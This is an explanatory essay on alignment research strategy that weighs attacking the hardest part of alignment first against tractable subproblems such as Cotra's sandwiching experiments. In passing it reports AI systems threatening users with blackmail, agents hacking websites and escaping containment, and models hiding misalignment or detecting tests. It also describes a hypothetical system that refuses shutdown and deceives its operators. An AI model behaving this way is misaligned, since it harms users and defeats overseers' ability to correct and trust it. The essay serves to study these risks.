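# Tractable subproblems or the hardest part of alignment: which to work on first

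## What the choice is between

AI alignment is the field of research concerned with making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. The problem comes from how modern AI is built. Developers train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, by changing those numbers a little at a time until the network's outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing its behaviour rule by rule. They then have to find out whether the system also does what they intended. Sometimes it does not, because the measure left out something they cared about or because the network learned behaviour that matches their intentions on the training examples but not elsewhere.

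The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how an early version of one leading chatbot threatened a user with blackmail, hacking and ruin, although nobody had intended it to. It is unclear whether incidents like that foreshadow worse ones, but later cases look more serious. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), misaligned AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools) have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. Models are also getting better at hiding their misalignment and recognizing when they are being tested, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it used to be.

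Many alignment researchers worry most about systems that do not exist yet. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) summarize the argument in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. An AI system may come to pursue an objective that its makers did not choose. If it is also smarter than they are, it has an incentive to hide that objective until people can no longer interfere. Supervision is the obvious remedy, but it gets harder as the need for it grows. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for handling severe risks from advanced AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect a system to become harder to oversee as its abilities further exceed the overseer's.

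Jha and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "alignment": that a system reliably does the tasks people give it, that it does not worsen undesirable trends in society, and that it does not pursue harmful goals of its own. A method that serves one of these aims can hurt another. For example, reducing a chatbot's tendency to invent facts makes it more reliable, but someone who fears an AI takeover may object that this makes a possibly deceptive system more competent without making it any safer. The dispute over which problems to work on first is mostly among people concerned about takeover, but researchers who seem to disagree about priorities sometimes have different aims.

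### A plan with several parts

Suppose a plan for alignment requires solving problems A, B and C. Researchers know how to make progress on A and B, but nobody knows how to solve C, and it may have no solution. *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a short post on an alignment research forum, uses this example and warns that researchers may drift toward A because it is manageable and gives a steady sense of progress. If C turns out to have no solution, the time spent on A is lost.

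C is the *hard part*, meaning the part of the alignment problem that a given researcher expects to make current plans fail. The definition refers to a given researcher because people disagree about which part that is. A and B are *tractable subproblems*, narrower problems on which a researcher can make measurable progress with present methods. They are usually tractable because they have a *feedback loop*, in which someone tries a method, observes the result and corrects the method. A short loop lets a researcher make many corrections in a year. C may have no feedback loop, either because the relevant AI systems do not exist or because nobody has worked out what success would look like.

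Three lines of research come up often in the argument. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot judge unaided. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out its internal computations. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, agency and optimization are, meant to apply to any powerful AI, not only today's neural networks.

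A single line of research can be both tractable and hard. In scalable oversight, for example, researchers can already run experiments with techniques such as giving the weaker overseer more computing power, or having two capable systems debate each other while the overseer judges. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that these techniques might not scale to superhuman systems. It also identifies a central gap in the approach, which is that nobody has verified that AI systems used as overseers are themselves aligned.

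Shah and colleagues at DeepMind faced this choice for a whole research programme. They could pursue general theoretical guarantees, which might not be ready in time, or rougher empirical methods that would be ready sooner. Because they find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, they mostly chose methods that fit the way companies already train models, and left goal drift and the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. This choice depends on an assumption they state openly, that AI abilities will not make large sudden jumps as the inputs to them gradually increase. If that is right, developers can test their methods and find flaws as systems improve, but otherwise the postponed problems could arrive before anyone has started on them.

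The A, B and C picture also rests on the unstated assumption that the plan is worthless unless every part works. A commenter on *Focus on the Hardest Part First* challenged this with the example of a start-up that matches parents with childcare places. Its C is to keep every user's view of the bookings both perfectly up to date and always available, even when the network fails, which computer scientists have proved impossible. The company would be foolish to start there, since it can make money with an imperfect booking system. The commenter would work on C first only if there were some reason to think it solvable, no way to get most of the value without it, and no easy way to check whether the approaches to A and B would work. He thought that combination almost never occurs.

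The post's author replied that in alignment it usually does, at least for the value of a partial solution. A company can earn a bit more by solving a problem a bit better, but he argued that an AI built on a 90 per cent understanding of alignment would still be close to 0 per cent aligned, and lethal. The commenter did not accept this and suspected that they disagreed about whether a single self-improving system would take control of everything. I don't expect an argument about research priorities alone to settle that. Someone who expects one decisive failure will think the whole plan fails if any part does, while someone who expects many smaller failures will see value in each part.

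### Hardest, likeliest to fail, most important

People who say "the hardest part" can mean the part that takes the most work, the part most likely to fail, or the part that matters most. These are often different parts. On a railway project, an embankment across a marsh may take thousands of labourers several years, but engineers know how to build one. Testing whether a river bed can carry a bridge pier may take only a week, but the river bed is more likely to stop the railway.

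Importance is a different matter again, and a small calculation with invented numbers helps. Say that the plan needs all three parts, that they succeed or fail independently, and that their chances of success are 90 per cent for A, 80 per cent for B and 10 per cent for C. The plan's chance is the product:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072, or 7.2 per cent.

Making A certain raises the plan's chance of success from 7.2 to 8 per cent, while raising C from 10 to 20 per cent doubles it to 14.4 per cent. In a plan like this, a given improvement in the weakest part is worth far more than the same improvement elsewhere.

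That is a strong reason to work on C, but it doesn't account for how much effort the improvement takes. If five years of work raised C only from 10 to 10.5 per cent, the plan's chance would rise to 7.56 per cent, and it would rise more if the same five years made A certain. So the part most likely to fail is the most important place to work only if work there improves its odds enough. Most of the disagreement about alignment priorities is about the size of that improvement, which nobody can measure in advance.

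### A project, a field and a person

The dispute also mixes three separate decisions. One is the order of steps inside a single project, where the same people will eventually have to do A, B and C and are choosing which to do first. *Focus on the Hardest Part First* is mainly about this decision, and it makes an exception to its advice when starting with A will help solve C, the hardest part, or show whether C can be solved at all.

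How a field should divide its effort is a separate question from what a particular team should do first, because a field has many people and can work on several problems at once. The sceptical commenter expected most useful progress to come from A and B, but still wanted some people working on C in case it proved solvable. He favoured A and B partly as insurance, since good solutions to them might strengthen an imperfect solution to C or point to another route that avoids C.

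There is also the individual's choice of problem, which depends on skills, temperament, employment and what everybody else is already doing. A person can also try to get the hard part solved indirectly, without working on it at the time. Another commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, once set the technical problems aside to write Harry Potter fan fiction. The post's author replied that Yudkowsky had hoped the book would produce a dozen better versions of himself, and had not then thought that matters would become critical in the 2020s.

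A researcher can consistently believe that a project should test its weakest assumption first, that the field should put most of its people on tractable work, and that a particular student should do neither and learn more mathematics instead. Much apparent disagreement arises when people take a claim about one of these, such as what the field should do, as a claim about another, such as what a student should do.

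### Hamming's question and Medawar's remark

Arguments about which problems to choose are much older than alignment research. Alignment researchers often appeal to Richard Hamming's 1986 talk *You and Your Research*. Hamming, a mathematician who had spent thirty years at Bell Labs, wanted to know why so few scientists make significant contributions.

At Bell Labs, Hamming used to eat lunch with the chemists. He first asked them what the important problems in their field were, and a week or so later which important problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were at Bell Labs working on things that were not important and would not lead to anything important. After that he had to find somebody else to eat with. That autumn one of the chemists, Dave McCall, told him he had thought about the remark all summer. McCall later became head of his department and a member of the National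 Academy of Engineering, while Hamming never heard of the others again. This is thin evidence, and oddly, McCall also told Hamming that he had not changed his research. Alignment researchers took the term *Hamming problem* from this story, and use it to mean the most important open problem in one's field.

The term drops a condition that Hamming insisted on: a problem is important only if somebody has a reasonable way of attacking it, however large the consequences of solving it would be. His examples were time travel, teleportation and antigravity, which nobody at Bell Labs had worked on in his time. Solving any of them would have brought a Nobel Prize and unlimited money, but he said they were not important problems "because we do not have an attack." He did not mean this as permission to play safe, and he complained that the average scientist spends almost all his time on problems that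 he himself believes will not be important.

In the rest of the talk, Hamming explained what to do while no attack is available. He said great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. He also thought fame had damaged his colleague Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, because famous people try to get big results at once and stop working on the small problems that lead to them. Hamming's own rule for choosing small problems was never again to solve an isolated one except as representative of a class.

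The biologist Peter Medawar reached a view similar to Hamming's while defending scientists against the writer Arthur Koestler, who had complained that they avoid the big, hard questions. Hamming, by contrast, was criticizing scientists for timidity. In *The Art of the Soluble*, Medawar (1967) replied to Koestler that nobody admires a scientist for failing at problems beyond his competence, and that "good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve." Taylor (1991), in *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble*, quotes more of the passage, including Medawar's conclusion that some of the most important problems in biology had for this reason not yet reached the agenda of practical research.

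Medawar's sentence requires a problem to be both important and soluble, and people tend to quote him for whichever requirement they need. The evolutionary biologist George Williams, in a reply for Edge's *What Questions Are You Asking Yourself?* (1998), took from him that a problem has to be soluble to be scientifically important. Chemistry World's *Why working on something that's just 'interesting' is not enough* instead draws on Medawar for the lesson that anyone who wants to make important discoveries must study important problems.

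Both sides in the alignment dispute can therefore claim the tradition. Researchers who would start with the part they expect to fail can cite Hamming's questions at the lunch table, while those who would start with solvable subproblems can cite Medawar's sentence and Hamming's condition that there be a reasonable attack. Neither man explained how to tell whether an attack is reasonable before trying it, and Medawar further blurred the line between soluble and insoluble problems when he described research as "the art of making difficult problems soluble" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Sir Peter B. Medawar*). Hamming told a story, which he could not vouch for, about physicists at Berkeley who had the evidence for nuclear fission in their data but did not get around to analysing it because they were busy building more equipment. Some alignment researchers fear that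 their field is in the same position, and others think that working directly on the hard part today would be closer to working on antigravity.

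## The case for working first on the part expected to fail

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the fullest case for working first on the part expected to fail in two essays of July 2022. He says people often wrongly assume he thinks alignment is extraordinarily difficult. He regards it as a normal scientific problem, about as hard as others that humanity has solved. But he thinks people probably have to solve it before they have spent much time around the AI systems concerned, because he expects people to kill themselves by accident within a few years of building them. That alone would not make him despair. He is pessimistic because he sees almost nobody working on the parts that matter most.

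### The sharp left turn

Soares expects current plans to fail because of how AI systems generalize, meaning how they behave in situations unlike their training. He expects their abilities to carry over to such situations much better than their alignment will.

In Soares's scenario, a company trains a system on many tasks, and at some point the system starts to do well far outside them. It masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone, probably without any training in its most impressive feats. Humans similarly reached the Moon without natural selection having selected for skill at rocket engineering. But the training that made the system behave well does not generalize as far as its abilities do. Soares calls this the sharp left turn.

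His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of their genes they and their relatives pass on. It gave them hunger and sexual desire, which served fitness well in their environment. Humans eventually became clever enough to understand genetic fitness and could have pursued it deliberately. Instead they kept enjoying good food and sex, and invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

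Soares attributes the difference to something like an "attractor well" for abilities. A system learns the same ways of thinking accurately and usefully from very different tasks, because the same simple logic underlies all of them. Nothing comparable pulls the system's goals toward the ones its developers intended. Yudkowsky had made a similar point a month earlier in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with broad abilities at or above the human level) to be lethal. He argued that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but a goal that matches the developers' goal in every training example and differs elsewhere produces no error to correct.

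The new abilities can also damage whatever alignment the system had. A system that reasons well about consequences can work out that being switched off would interfere with almost any goal. Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that has trained its system in many video games to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to give good answers to moral questions. Its staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the left turn, the system still avoids the reasoning errors they trained out of it, but it no longer accepts shutdown and will deceive them if that helps.

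Some people objected to this story, telling Soares that a larger organization would already have a slightly weaker AI to keep the first dangerous one in check. He answered that humans appeared among the other animals and broke sharply with earlier trends in speed, altitude and carrying capacity. When they replied that natural selection is not a clever designer, or that culture explains the human advantage, he declined to argue further. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better analogy than natural selection. He expects that if careful breeders had selected humans for friendliness and for accepting correction, those traits would have held across the present range of human ability and perhaps well beyond it.

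Soares grants that people who can foresee the problem have a better chance than natural selection did. Yudkowsky answers this kind of objection by pointing out that evolution is the only observed case of an optimization process producing general intelligence. That is a reason to take the case seriously, but it also means that the whole forecast depends on a single example of an unplanned process.

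### A test for research plans

In his second essay, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares went through the research proposals he knew of and asked whether each one, if it succeeded on its own terms, would address the sharp left turn. A plan he expected to fail could still pass this test, because he was not asking how likely it was to succeed.

Soares wrote most of the essay as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers. He warned that he was probably misunderstanding some proposals and making others stupider than they were. He had shown only a few of the dialogues to the researchers they portrayed.

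Soares discussed one proposal, training AI systems to be truthful, in an imagined conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt. If an AI always told the truth, its developers could ask it whether it was plotting against them. Soares replied that nobody knows how to keep a system truthful, or keep it aimed at anything else, through a sharp left turn. He thinks nobody could even build an AI that reliably fills the universe with diamonds, which are just carbon atoms in a particular arrangement. Truth is a much harder target, because defining it means deciding what counts as manipulating a listener and what a speaker may honestly leave out. So the plan assumes that somebody has already solved the central problem.

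In eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, developers would train a second system alongside the main one to report what the main one knows, including any thoughts of deceiving people. A third system would use those reports to expose bad behaviour so that training could correct it. Soares doubts that this would still work after the left turn. The main system may gain its new abilities some other way than through training, much as humans gained most of theirs through culture rather than genes, and training would then have little control over them. The second system may also be unable to read the main system's new concepts. He compares this to scanning animal brains throughout evolution, decoding the visual cortex quite well, and then meeting a creature that does topology. If the second system keeps up, it must have become very capable too, and developers would have to keep it honest as well.

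The proposal that passed was John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. Wentworth suspects that the structure of the world would lead any capable mind to certain concepts. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) gives the example of gas in a box. The molecules collide so chaotically that an observer soon loses track of almost everything about them. The best available predictions then use only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence. If many concepts work like this, people might learn to find them inside an AI and aim the AI at one of them. Soares did not believe the key hypothesis, at least not in the form the plan needed, but he thought that if it were true and the work succeeded, it would solve a big chunk of the problem.

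He counted about three approaches, all supported by MIRI, that addressed a piece of the hard problem. One or two others might help if they went far better than he expected, and another two might add a little safety if somebody else solved the central difficulty. At least nine assumed the problem away or aimed to avoid it. He thought few people worked on the approaches he liked.

His reason for keeping a plan's aim apart from its odds comes out in a remark about numbers. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely uncorrelated plans that would each solve the problem if they worked, he would start to feel hopeful even though he expected any particular one to fail. With invented figures, suppose each plan has an independent 2 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of three such plans works is

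1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.06, or 6 per cent,

and for a hundred plans it is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87 per cent.

A hundred plans that would not address the problem even if they succeeded would not raise that figure. The calculation is generous, because researchers who share a background and read the same essays tend to make the same mistakes.

Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments that he and his co-authors had not been trying to solve the hard part with truthful AI. They hoped it would leave society better able to handle difficult problems and attract talented people whose work might overlap with alignment. He accepted that Soares could criticize him for avoiding the hard part, but not for missing the point. He could not see the hard part clearly, and he feared that attacking it too early would produce work he would later find irrelevant. He preferred something like the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck's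 "rising sea", in which general understanding gradually builds up around a problem until it can be solved, though he admitted that he might never solve it this way.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the few researchers the essay quotes directly, gave a different reason. His group was studying how an AI should extend its goals when its picture of the world changes. It had published a small test using pictures of faces with text on them. The text matched the expression in every labelled picture, but not in some of the unlabelled ones. A good algorithm would notice that the labels might refer to either the text or the expression and ask a person which was meant. After many years on the problem, Armstrong had concluded that further insight would, at least for now, have to come from experiments rather than philosophy or mathematics. Soares thought the technique was worth having but could not see how it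 would help to aim a system after a left turn.

### Death by problem not assailed

Soares forecast "death by problem not assailed" more than "death by problem too hard". He compared the field to pandemic planners who neglect the real disaster scenarios and spend most of their effort getting people to eat healthily to strengthen their immune systems. He was happy for some people to look for a way round the central problem, as long as others worked on it directly.

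Many of Soares's critics expected to find out in time if he was right, because alignment would then start to look harder than other training. For example, language models would be mysteriously worse at ethical questions than at other questions. Soares said his view doesn't predict this. He expected little more advance evidence than people already had, and thought AI systems would keep improving on measures of alignment before the left turn, creating a false sense of security.

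Soares recognized that this sounds unfalsifiable. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a left turn, though he could not say in advance which levels. He also admitted that people who are sceptical now are likely to stay sceptical until it is too late. He may be right, but then he can't expect experiments on current systems to persuade anyone, and his opponents can't use their successes against him.

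Since then there have been plenty of warnings of some kind. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, trace the recent hacking of outside companies back to May 2026, when AI agents got loose inside OpenAI and reached the internet. A year earlier, Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had claimed that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Soares told an interviewer for Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026) that he sees signs of the danger in such incidents. When a reporter asked Yudkowsky about Anthropic's research on AI systems that scheme, he said it was good that the company was looking for such behaviour, but that the research did not change his view of how dangerous superintelligence would be, since he had always expected the behaviour to appear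 eventually.

In the book's online supplement, the page *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* uses the submersible *Titan* to explain why warnings might not help. Its maker, OceanGate, told critics of the carbon-fibre hull that sensors would give warning before it failed. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang during an ascent, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in strain. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. More dives followed without trouble, and in June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are similarly taking measurements without a theory for working out which readings are dangerous or what to do about them.

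OceanGate's readings were useless to people who could not interpret them, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. But outside experts were able to warn about the hull because they worked in a mature field, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that such fields usually grow by trial and error. Someone could accept this whole account and still think that AI researchers need many more measurements before they can have a theory.

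Some researchers who study current models also don't take good behaviour as proof that alignment is solved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for staff at the AI company Anthropic, makes the claim in its title while describing most current language models as pretty well aligned.

### Going round the hard part

Wentworth reached a similar conclusion from reading other people's project ideas. In the same month as Soares's essays, he published the principles he uses to judge such ideas. The one he considered most important for new researchers was to tackle the Hamming problems. By far the most common failure he saw was looking for clever ways around the hard part, or clever reasons to ignore it.

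He listed three of these and admitted that his summaries were not the most charitable. Most often, people plan to align some future AI without understanding the hard part, then have that AI solve it. Others say there is no time for the hard part because it is hard, and go on as if they could solve alignment without it. Still others recruit and train new researchers, hoping that one of them will solve the hard part.

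Wentworth objected that when researchers try to get around the hard part and fail, the field has lost several years and is no closer to solving it, whereas if they attack it directly and fail, they may learn something about it. He thought this explained the common complaint that alignment research mostly does not build on itself. He agreed that trying dumb ideas is useful on a new problem, because their failures show where the difficulty lies. But he thought that anyone who knows the hard part well enough to avoid it has already learned most of what they could learn from those failures.

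By the hard part he mostly meant understanding agency in general and what goes on inside neural networks. Under his other principles, which are meant to make this work concrete, researchers should study a system's internal structure as well as its behaviour, start with an intuitive story about what they expect to find, and then turn the story's vague ideas into something they can test or prove. He thinks most of the difficulty and value lie in that last step, so he would make it the main work of a project.

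In a reply, Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, agreed that avoiding the hard part rarely works, but asked what to do if the hard part is impossible. He suggested trying to prove that it is, and pointed out that in theoretical computer science an impossibility result often just means that researchers have to reframe the problem a little. This advice is useful for a mathematical problem, but harder to apply when nobody has yet stated the problem precisely enough to prove anything about it.

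Another commenter defended looking for cheats, meaning solutions that work however the individual difficulties turn out. Machine learning is one, since it lets people build systems for tasks they do not understand. The commenter agreed that nobody finds a good cheat without a rough idea of where the hard parts are. A third commenter suggested that researchers should choose the easiest overall route to a good outcome, then work on the hardest necessary part of that route. Wentworth replied that this was exactly right, and that those parts were what he meant by Hamming problems. His principle therefore allows researchers to look for an easier route, as long as they do not skip the part of it that nobody knows how to do.

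### Yudkowsky on worthless work

Yudkowsky's version is harsher, though he sets a low bar for a solution. In his 2022 list he said he would accept a powerful AI that did something important enough to prevent the disaster and had less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks the problem can be solved in principle, and guessed that people could build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

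He worries about having to succeed on the first dangerous attempt. Researchers can learn from weaker systems, but he expects that many problems won't show up in them. One example is an AI that deliberately fools its operators into thinking it is better aligned than it is. If this problem appears about as early as the typical one, around half of the problems of superintelligence will appear later, in systems that may already be hiding things. He agreed that it would help to produce such problems early, under safe conditions, but researchers would have to foresee which problems were coming and produce them in the right form.

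He claimed that almost everyone in the field was working on problems where they could appear to succeed, publish a paper and get funding. Worse, he said, the field could not recognize real progress if it happened, so another billion dollars would produce mostly noise and drown out what little progress there was. He also argued that if interpretability research revealed that a medium-strength AI was planning to kill us, we still wouldn't know how to build a strong one that wasn't.

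Yudkowsky gave these judgements as his own reading of the field, with no survey or case studies behind them. They also create a difficulty for his side. If the field cannot tell good work from bad, it cannot tell a promising attack on the hard part from a hopeless one, whereas short feedback loops give at least some protection against fooling oneself. His answer in 2022 was more or less that he could tell, though he did not have the stamina to evaluate everybody.

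### What the argument needs

The case depends on four premises, which can fail separately. One is that the hard part is necessary, as C was in the plan with parts A, B and C. Some researchers hope to use many narrow AI services instead of powerful general systems. Soares expects that somebody else would build a dangerous general system before the narrow ones could prevent it, and Yudkowsky made the same objection to any plan that relies on weak, safe AI. The hard part would be much less urgent without that race, which Soares now hopes to stop. He told Exame that the United States and China should track advanced AI chips as they would fissile material, and that an agreement between the two would be enough.

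The case also assumes that researchers can already identify the hard part. Wentworth looks for "robust bottlenecks", problems on which a wide range of plans get stuck, to avoid betting on one plan. That is a sensible precaution, but Cotton-Barratt had also looked for the hard part and found it too elusive to work on. Those who say they can identify it also describe it differently, Soares as a failure of alignment to generalize and Wentworth as a lack of understanding of agency and abstraction.

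The argument also depends on effort making a difference, and Soares's own estimates are discouraging. He wrote that he had tried to solve the problem for a few years and failed, and that research of the kind he favours would take a century at its recent pace. He hoped that early breakthroughs might speed things up, or that fifty people might manage what three to six had not. According to Exame, he gave up on the technical route with the 2025 book. Wentworth still plans to work on theory until very late, even if powerful AI comes soon. He argues that trial and error works well in engineering mainly where theory has already narrowed the search. One reader of his 2025 update thought his progress was slow by his own timetable, and accused him of jumping to a general theory from a few examples.

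Supporters of this argument disagree about its last premise, that easier work does not help with the hard part. *Returning to ARC*, an essay named after the Alignment Research Center, supports the premise by arguing that methods for catching or discouraging malicious behaviour may all fail at about the same time, when humans with untrusted AI advisers can no longer recognize such behaviour even if somebody points it out. Having many such methods would then add little protection.

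Yet Soares never held the premise in its strong form. He said that solving the generalization problem was necessary but not sufficient, and he endorsed work on other real problems. He wanted humanity to put more effort into interpretability. He expected it to multiply the effect of some other plan, but doubted that it would get far enough to solve the hard part alone. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he called interpretability an important foundation stone for a future science of artificial minds. By 2026 he was comparing company safety teams to alchemists who install fume hoods, which help, but not with making the potion of immortality.

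## The case for solvable subproblems

Many alignment researchers think that easier work can help with the hard part. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) is one of the fullest arguments for starting with problems that researchers can work on now. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, but wrote in a personal capacity. She expected that people would eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than almost anyone at almost everything. She thought the closest practice available in 2021 was supervising a model that knew more than its supervisors about one subject.

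### Practising on existing models

Cotra's main example was medical advice. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, had learned from a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies. She thought it could probably give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But OpenAI had trained it to predict text, so it tended to answer as a random internet user might. She wanted to know how people who understood less about medicine than GPT-3 could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had succeeded.

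She called such a model "narrowly superhuman", meaning it could do better than some large group of people at one task, even if experts could still beat it. She was interested in tasks with no simple formula for success. Go has one, since every game ends in a win or a loss, and that signal was enough to train AlphaGo Zero to play better than any human. Nobody can score medical advice that way. Developers can instead train a model on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But if the model knows more than the raters, their ratings may not reward its best answers.

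Cotra knew that this could sound like ordinary product development. She therefore ruled out making models bigger, and asked researchers to choose hard tasks. Their methods should work in any subject, and should not need much more human labour if the model were 10 or 100 times larger. A company would normally pick easy tasks, hire the best experts it could find and build their knowledge into the product. She also doubted that companies would do the work quickly if left to themselves. Paul Christiano, who was worried about long-term risk, had led an OpenAI project that used human feedback to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. She thought that without him, a paper of similar scale and quality might well not have appeared for another year or so.

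Yudkowsky commented on Cotra's draft in March 2021 and was much friendlier than she had expected. He endorsed her description of his position as "cautious relative optimism", compared with his opinion of most other alignment work outside MIRI. He was interested in the fact that GPT-3 plainly contained medical knowledge, yet nobody knew where it was or how to make the model use it. He said everyone would die if AI systems were still that opaque when they became superhuman. He therefore wanted researchers to look inside the model, and worried that Cotra's instructions would lead them to train it from outside instead. He also said that 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work especially well, so a call for research should state the problem precisely and leave the method open. Cotra mostly agreed, and revised the draft to present her own formula as one example.

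He judged the field more harshly a year later, which is compatible with this, since in 2021 he was praising a kind of project that hardly anybody had tried yet.

### Sandwiching

Cotra's most concrete suggestion was an experiment she called sandwiching, which places a model between people who are worse than it at a task and people who are better. She illustrated it with coding, translation and answering questions in fields such as physics. It also fits medical advice, where untrained crowd workers are worse than the model and doctors are better.

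Researchers first have doctors train a copy of the model by writing good answers and rating its attempts, which shows how good its advice can become under expert supervision. They then ask the crowd workers to train another copy to the same standard, using any help that doesn't rely on the doctors' expertise. For example, the workers might use AI tools to explain medical terms or find and summarize research, split a question among many people, or get the model to explain its reasons in simpler language. Finally, the doctors judge the advice of both copies.

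Suppose, with invented numbers, that the doctors approve of 50 per cent of the original model's answers, 80 per cent of the answers from the copy they trained, and 65 per cent of the answers from the crowd workers' copy. The workers have then recovered

(65 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.5,

or half of what expert supervision added. Researchers can change the method and see whether the fraction rises, which gives them the feedback loop that work on superhuman systems lacks.

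*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) turned the idea into a research programme with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts make repeated attempts to align the model. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight technique and run the inner loop again. The non-experts also need justified confidence in the result, because good advice does little to help a patient who can't tell it from bad advice. In a first test, people simply questioned a chatbot, which worked imperfectly but surprisingly well. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to people who ask an AI to write software that they could not write or check themselves.

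Wentworth raised the most serious objection to Cotra's general approach when her post appeared. He expected any project that judged its success entirely by human feedback to be "completely and totally doomed". Human feedback rewards answers that look good to people, so a model can learn to produce answers that look good but aren't. For example, someone who asks for a fusion power plant design may not think to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb. Wentworth also expected these projects to produce the most impressive demonstrations, because their models are trained to impress people.

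He made an exception for sandwiching, which he found the most promising idea in the post, because the doctors can catch advice that merely looks good to the crowd workers. The test works only if the doctors contribute nothing to the workers' training, a condition he expected many readers to miss. Cotra agreed and said she should have emphasized it more.

Even so, he thought there was an 80 per cent chance that nobody could solve the sandwiching problem in a way that worked across subjects without major conceptual progress. He compared it to the problem of a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract but doesn't know the law, working with a lawyer who knows the law but not what she wants. People have faced that problem for centuries, and he thought an owner who also knew the law would still usually get a much better contract. Cotra was less pessimistic, because few people had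 worked on the sandwiching problem and nobody knew whether it was fairly easy or very hard. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested that AI might allow something too expensive for ordinary businesses, such as the equivalent of the owner studying law for a year before signing.

Sandwiching also needs experts whose judgement everyone accepts. Another commenter thought this was reasonable in medicine but not in ethics, where experts might disagree with each other and crowd workers might reject their conclusions without being mistaken. Wentworth was less worried, because he thought an AI whose remaining difficulties were with the questions people usually call moral would already share most human values, such as not killing its user to get a reward. That may be true of an AI that has really learned those values, but sandwiching tests a model on one task at a time, and values that people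 take for granted seldom come up as tasks.

The method also has a limit, because eventually a model will be better than every available expert. Cotra thought that techniques that had worked across many subjects and levels of supervisor ability would probably keep working as a model went from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. She suggested other checks for that stage. Researchers could give both groups the same AI assistance and see whether the less expert group still produced an equally good model. They could also train one stock-picking model on analysts' judgements and another on how the shares later performed, then compare the two.

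Yudkowsky warned against relying on this kind of extrapolation. The method might have worked only because the model could not yet understand human psychology in detail, or because the researchers had optimized it only a little. It might also work only when test conditions resemble training, and they would stop doing so once a powerful AI had changed the world around it. He wanted researchers to list the conditions of their experiment that the result might depend on. He still thought the experiments had some use, and his demand seems reasonable whichever side is right.

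In 2022 Cotra wrote an essay arguing that naive safety efforts would probably end in an AI takeover, and a reader asked whether she had changed her mind about her sandwiching proposal. She replied that she was still fairly optimistic about it as a way to test more careful techniques.

### What an easy problem can pay for

Cotra thought this work could reduce the risk from advanced AI in three ways. It would build up know-how and infrastructure, give people more helpful AI systems to rely on before more dangerous ones arrived, and improve the chance of finding or verifying a long-term solution. She attributed between a third and three quarters of the total value to the last of these, so by her figures between a quarter and two thirds would remain even if the work never contributed to a long-term solution. An easy problem can therefore be worth solving even if its solution does not extend to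 the full problem, but each benefit depends on its own assumption.

Tools are the simplest case. To train a model on human judgements, developers have to choose and train the judges, word the questions, combine conflicting answers and build software to collect them. Small decisions like these may determine whether a good idea works in practice. Tools for this work are useful later only if the eventual solution also learns from human judgement, which Cotra thought likely. They would be of little use after Soares's sharp left turn if a system's new abilities came from somewhere other than its training. One commenter thought it was easier to work out the implementation once the concept was right than the other way round, in which case building tools early could waste scarce time.

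The tools also have to arrive earlier than they otherwise would. Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, objected that companies would probably develop the know-how and the helpful assistants anyway. Cotra agreed, but thought that someone would probably also find long-term solutions anyway, so she counted every benefit as a speed-up. She guessed that without a deliberate push, this work would start a couple of years later and there would be less of it.

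Working on solvable subproblems may also improve researchers' judgement. Cotra favoured practising on something as close to the real task as possible, since a large model that already knows more than its supervisors forces people to deal with messy details that a toy example leaves out. This helps only if the mistakes that would cause failure in the real task also cause failure in practice. If present models rarely deceive their supervisors but future ones do, a researcher could spend years learning to trust the wrong signs.

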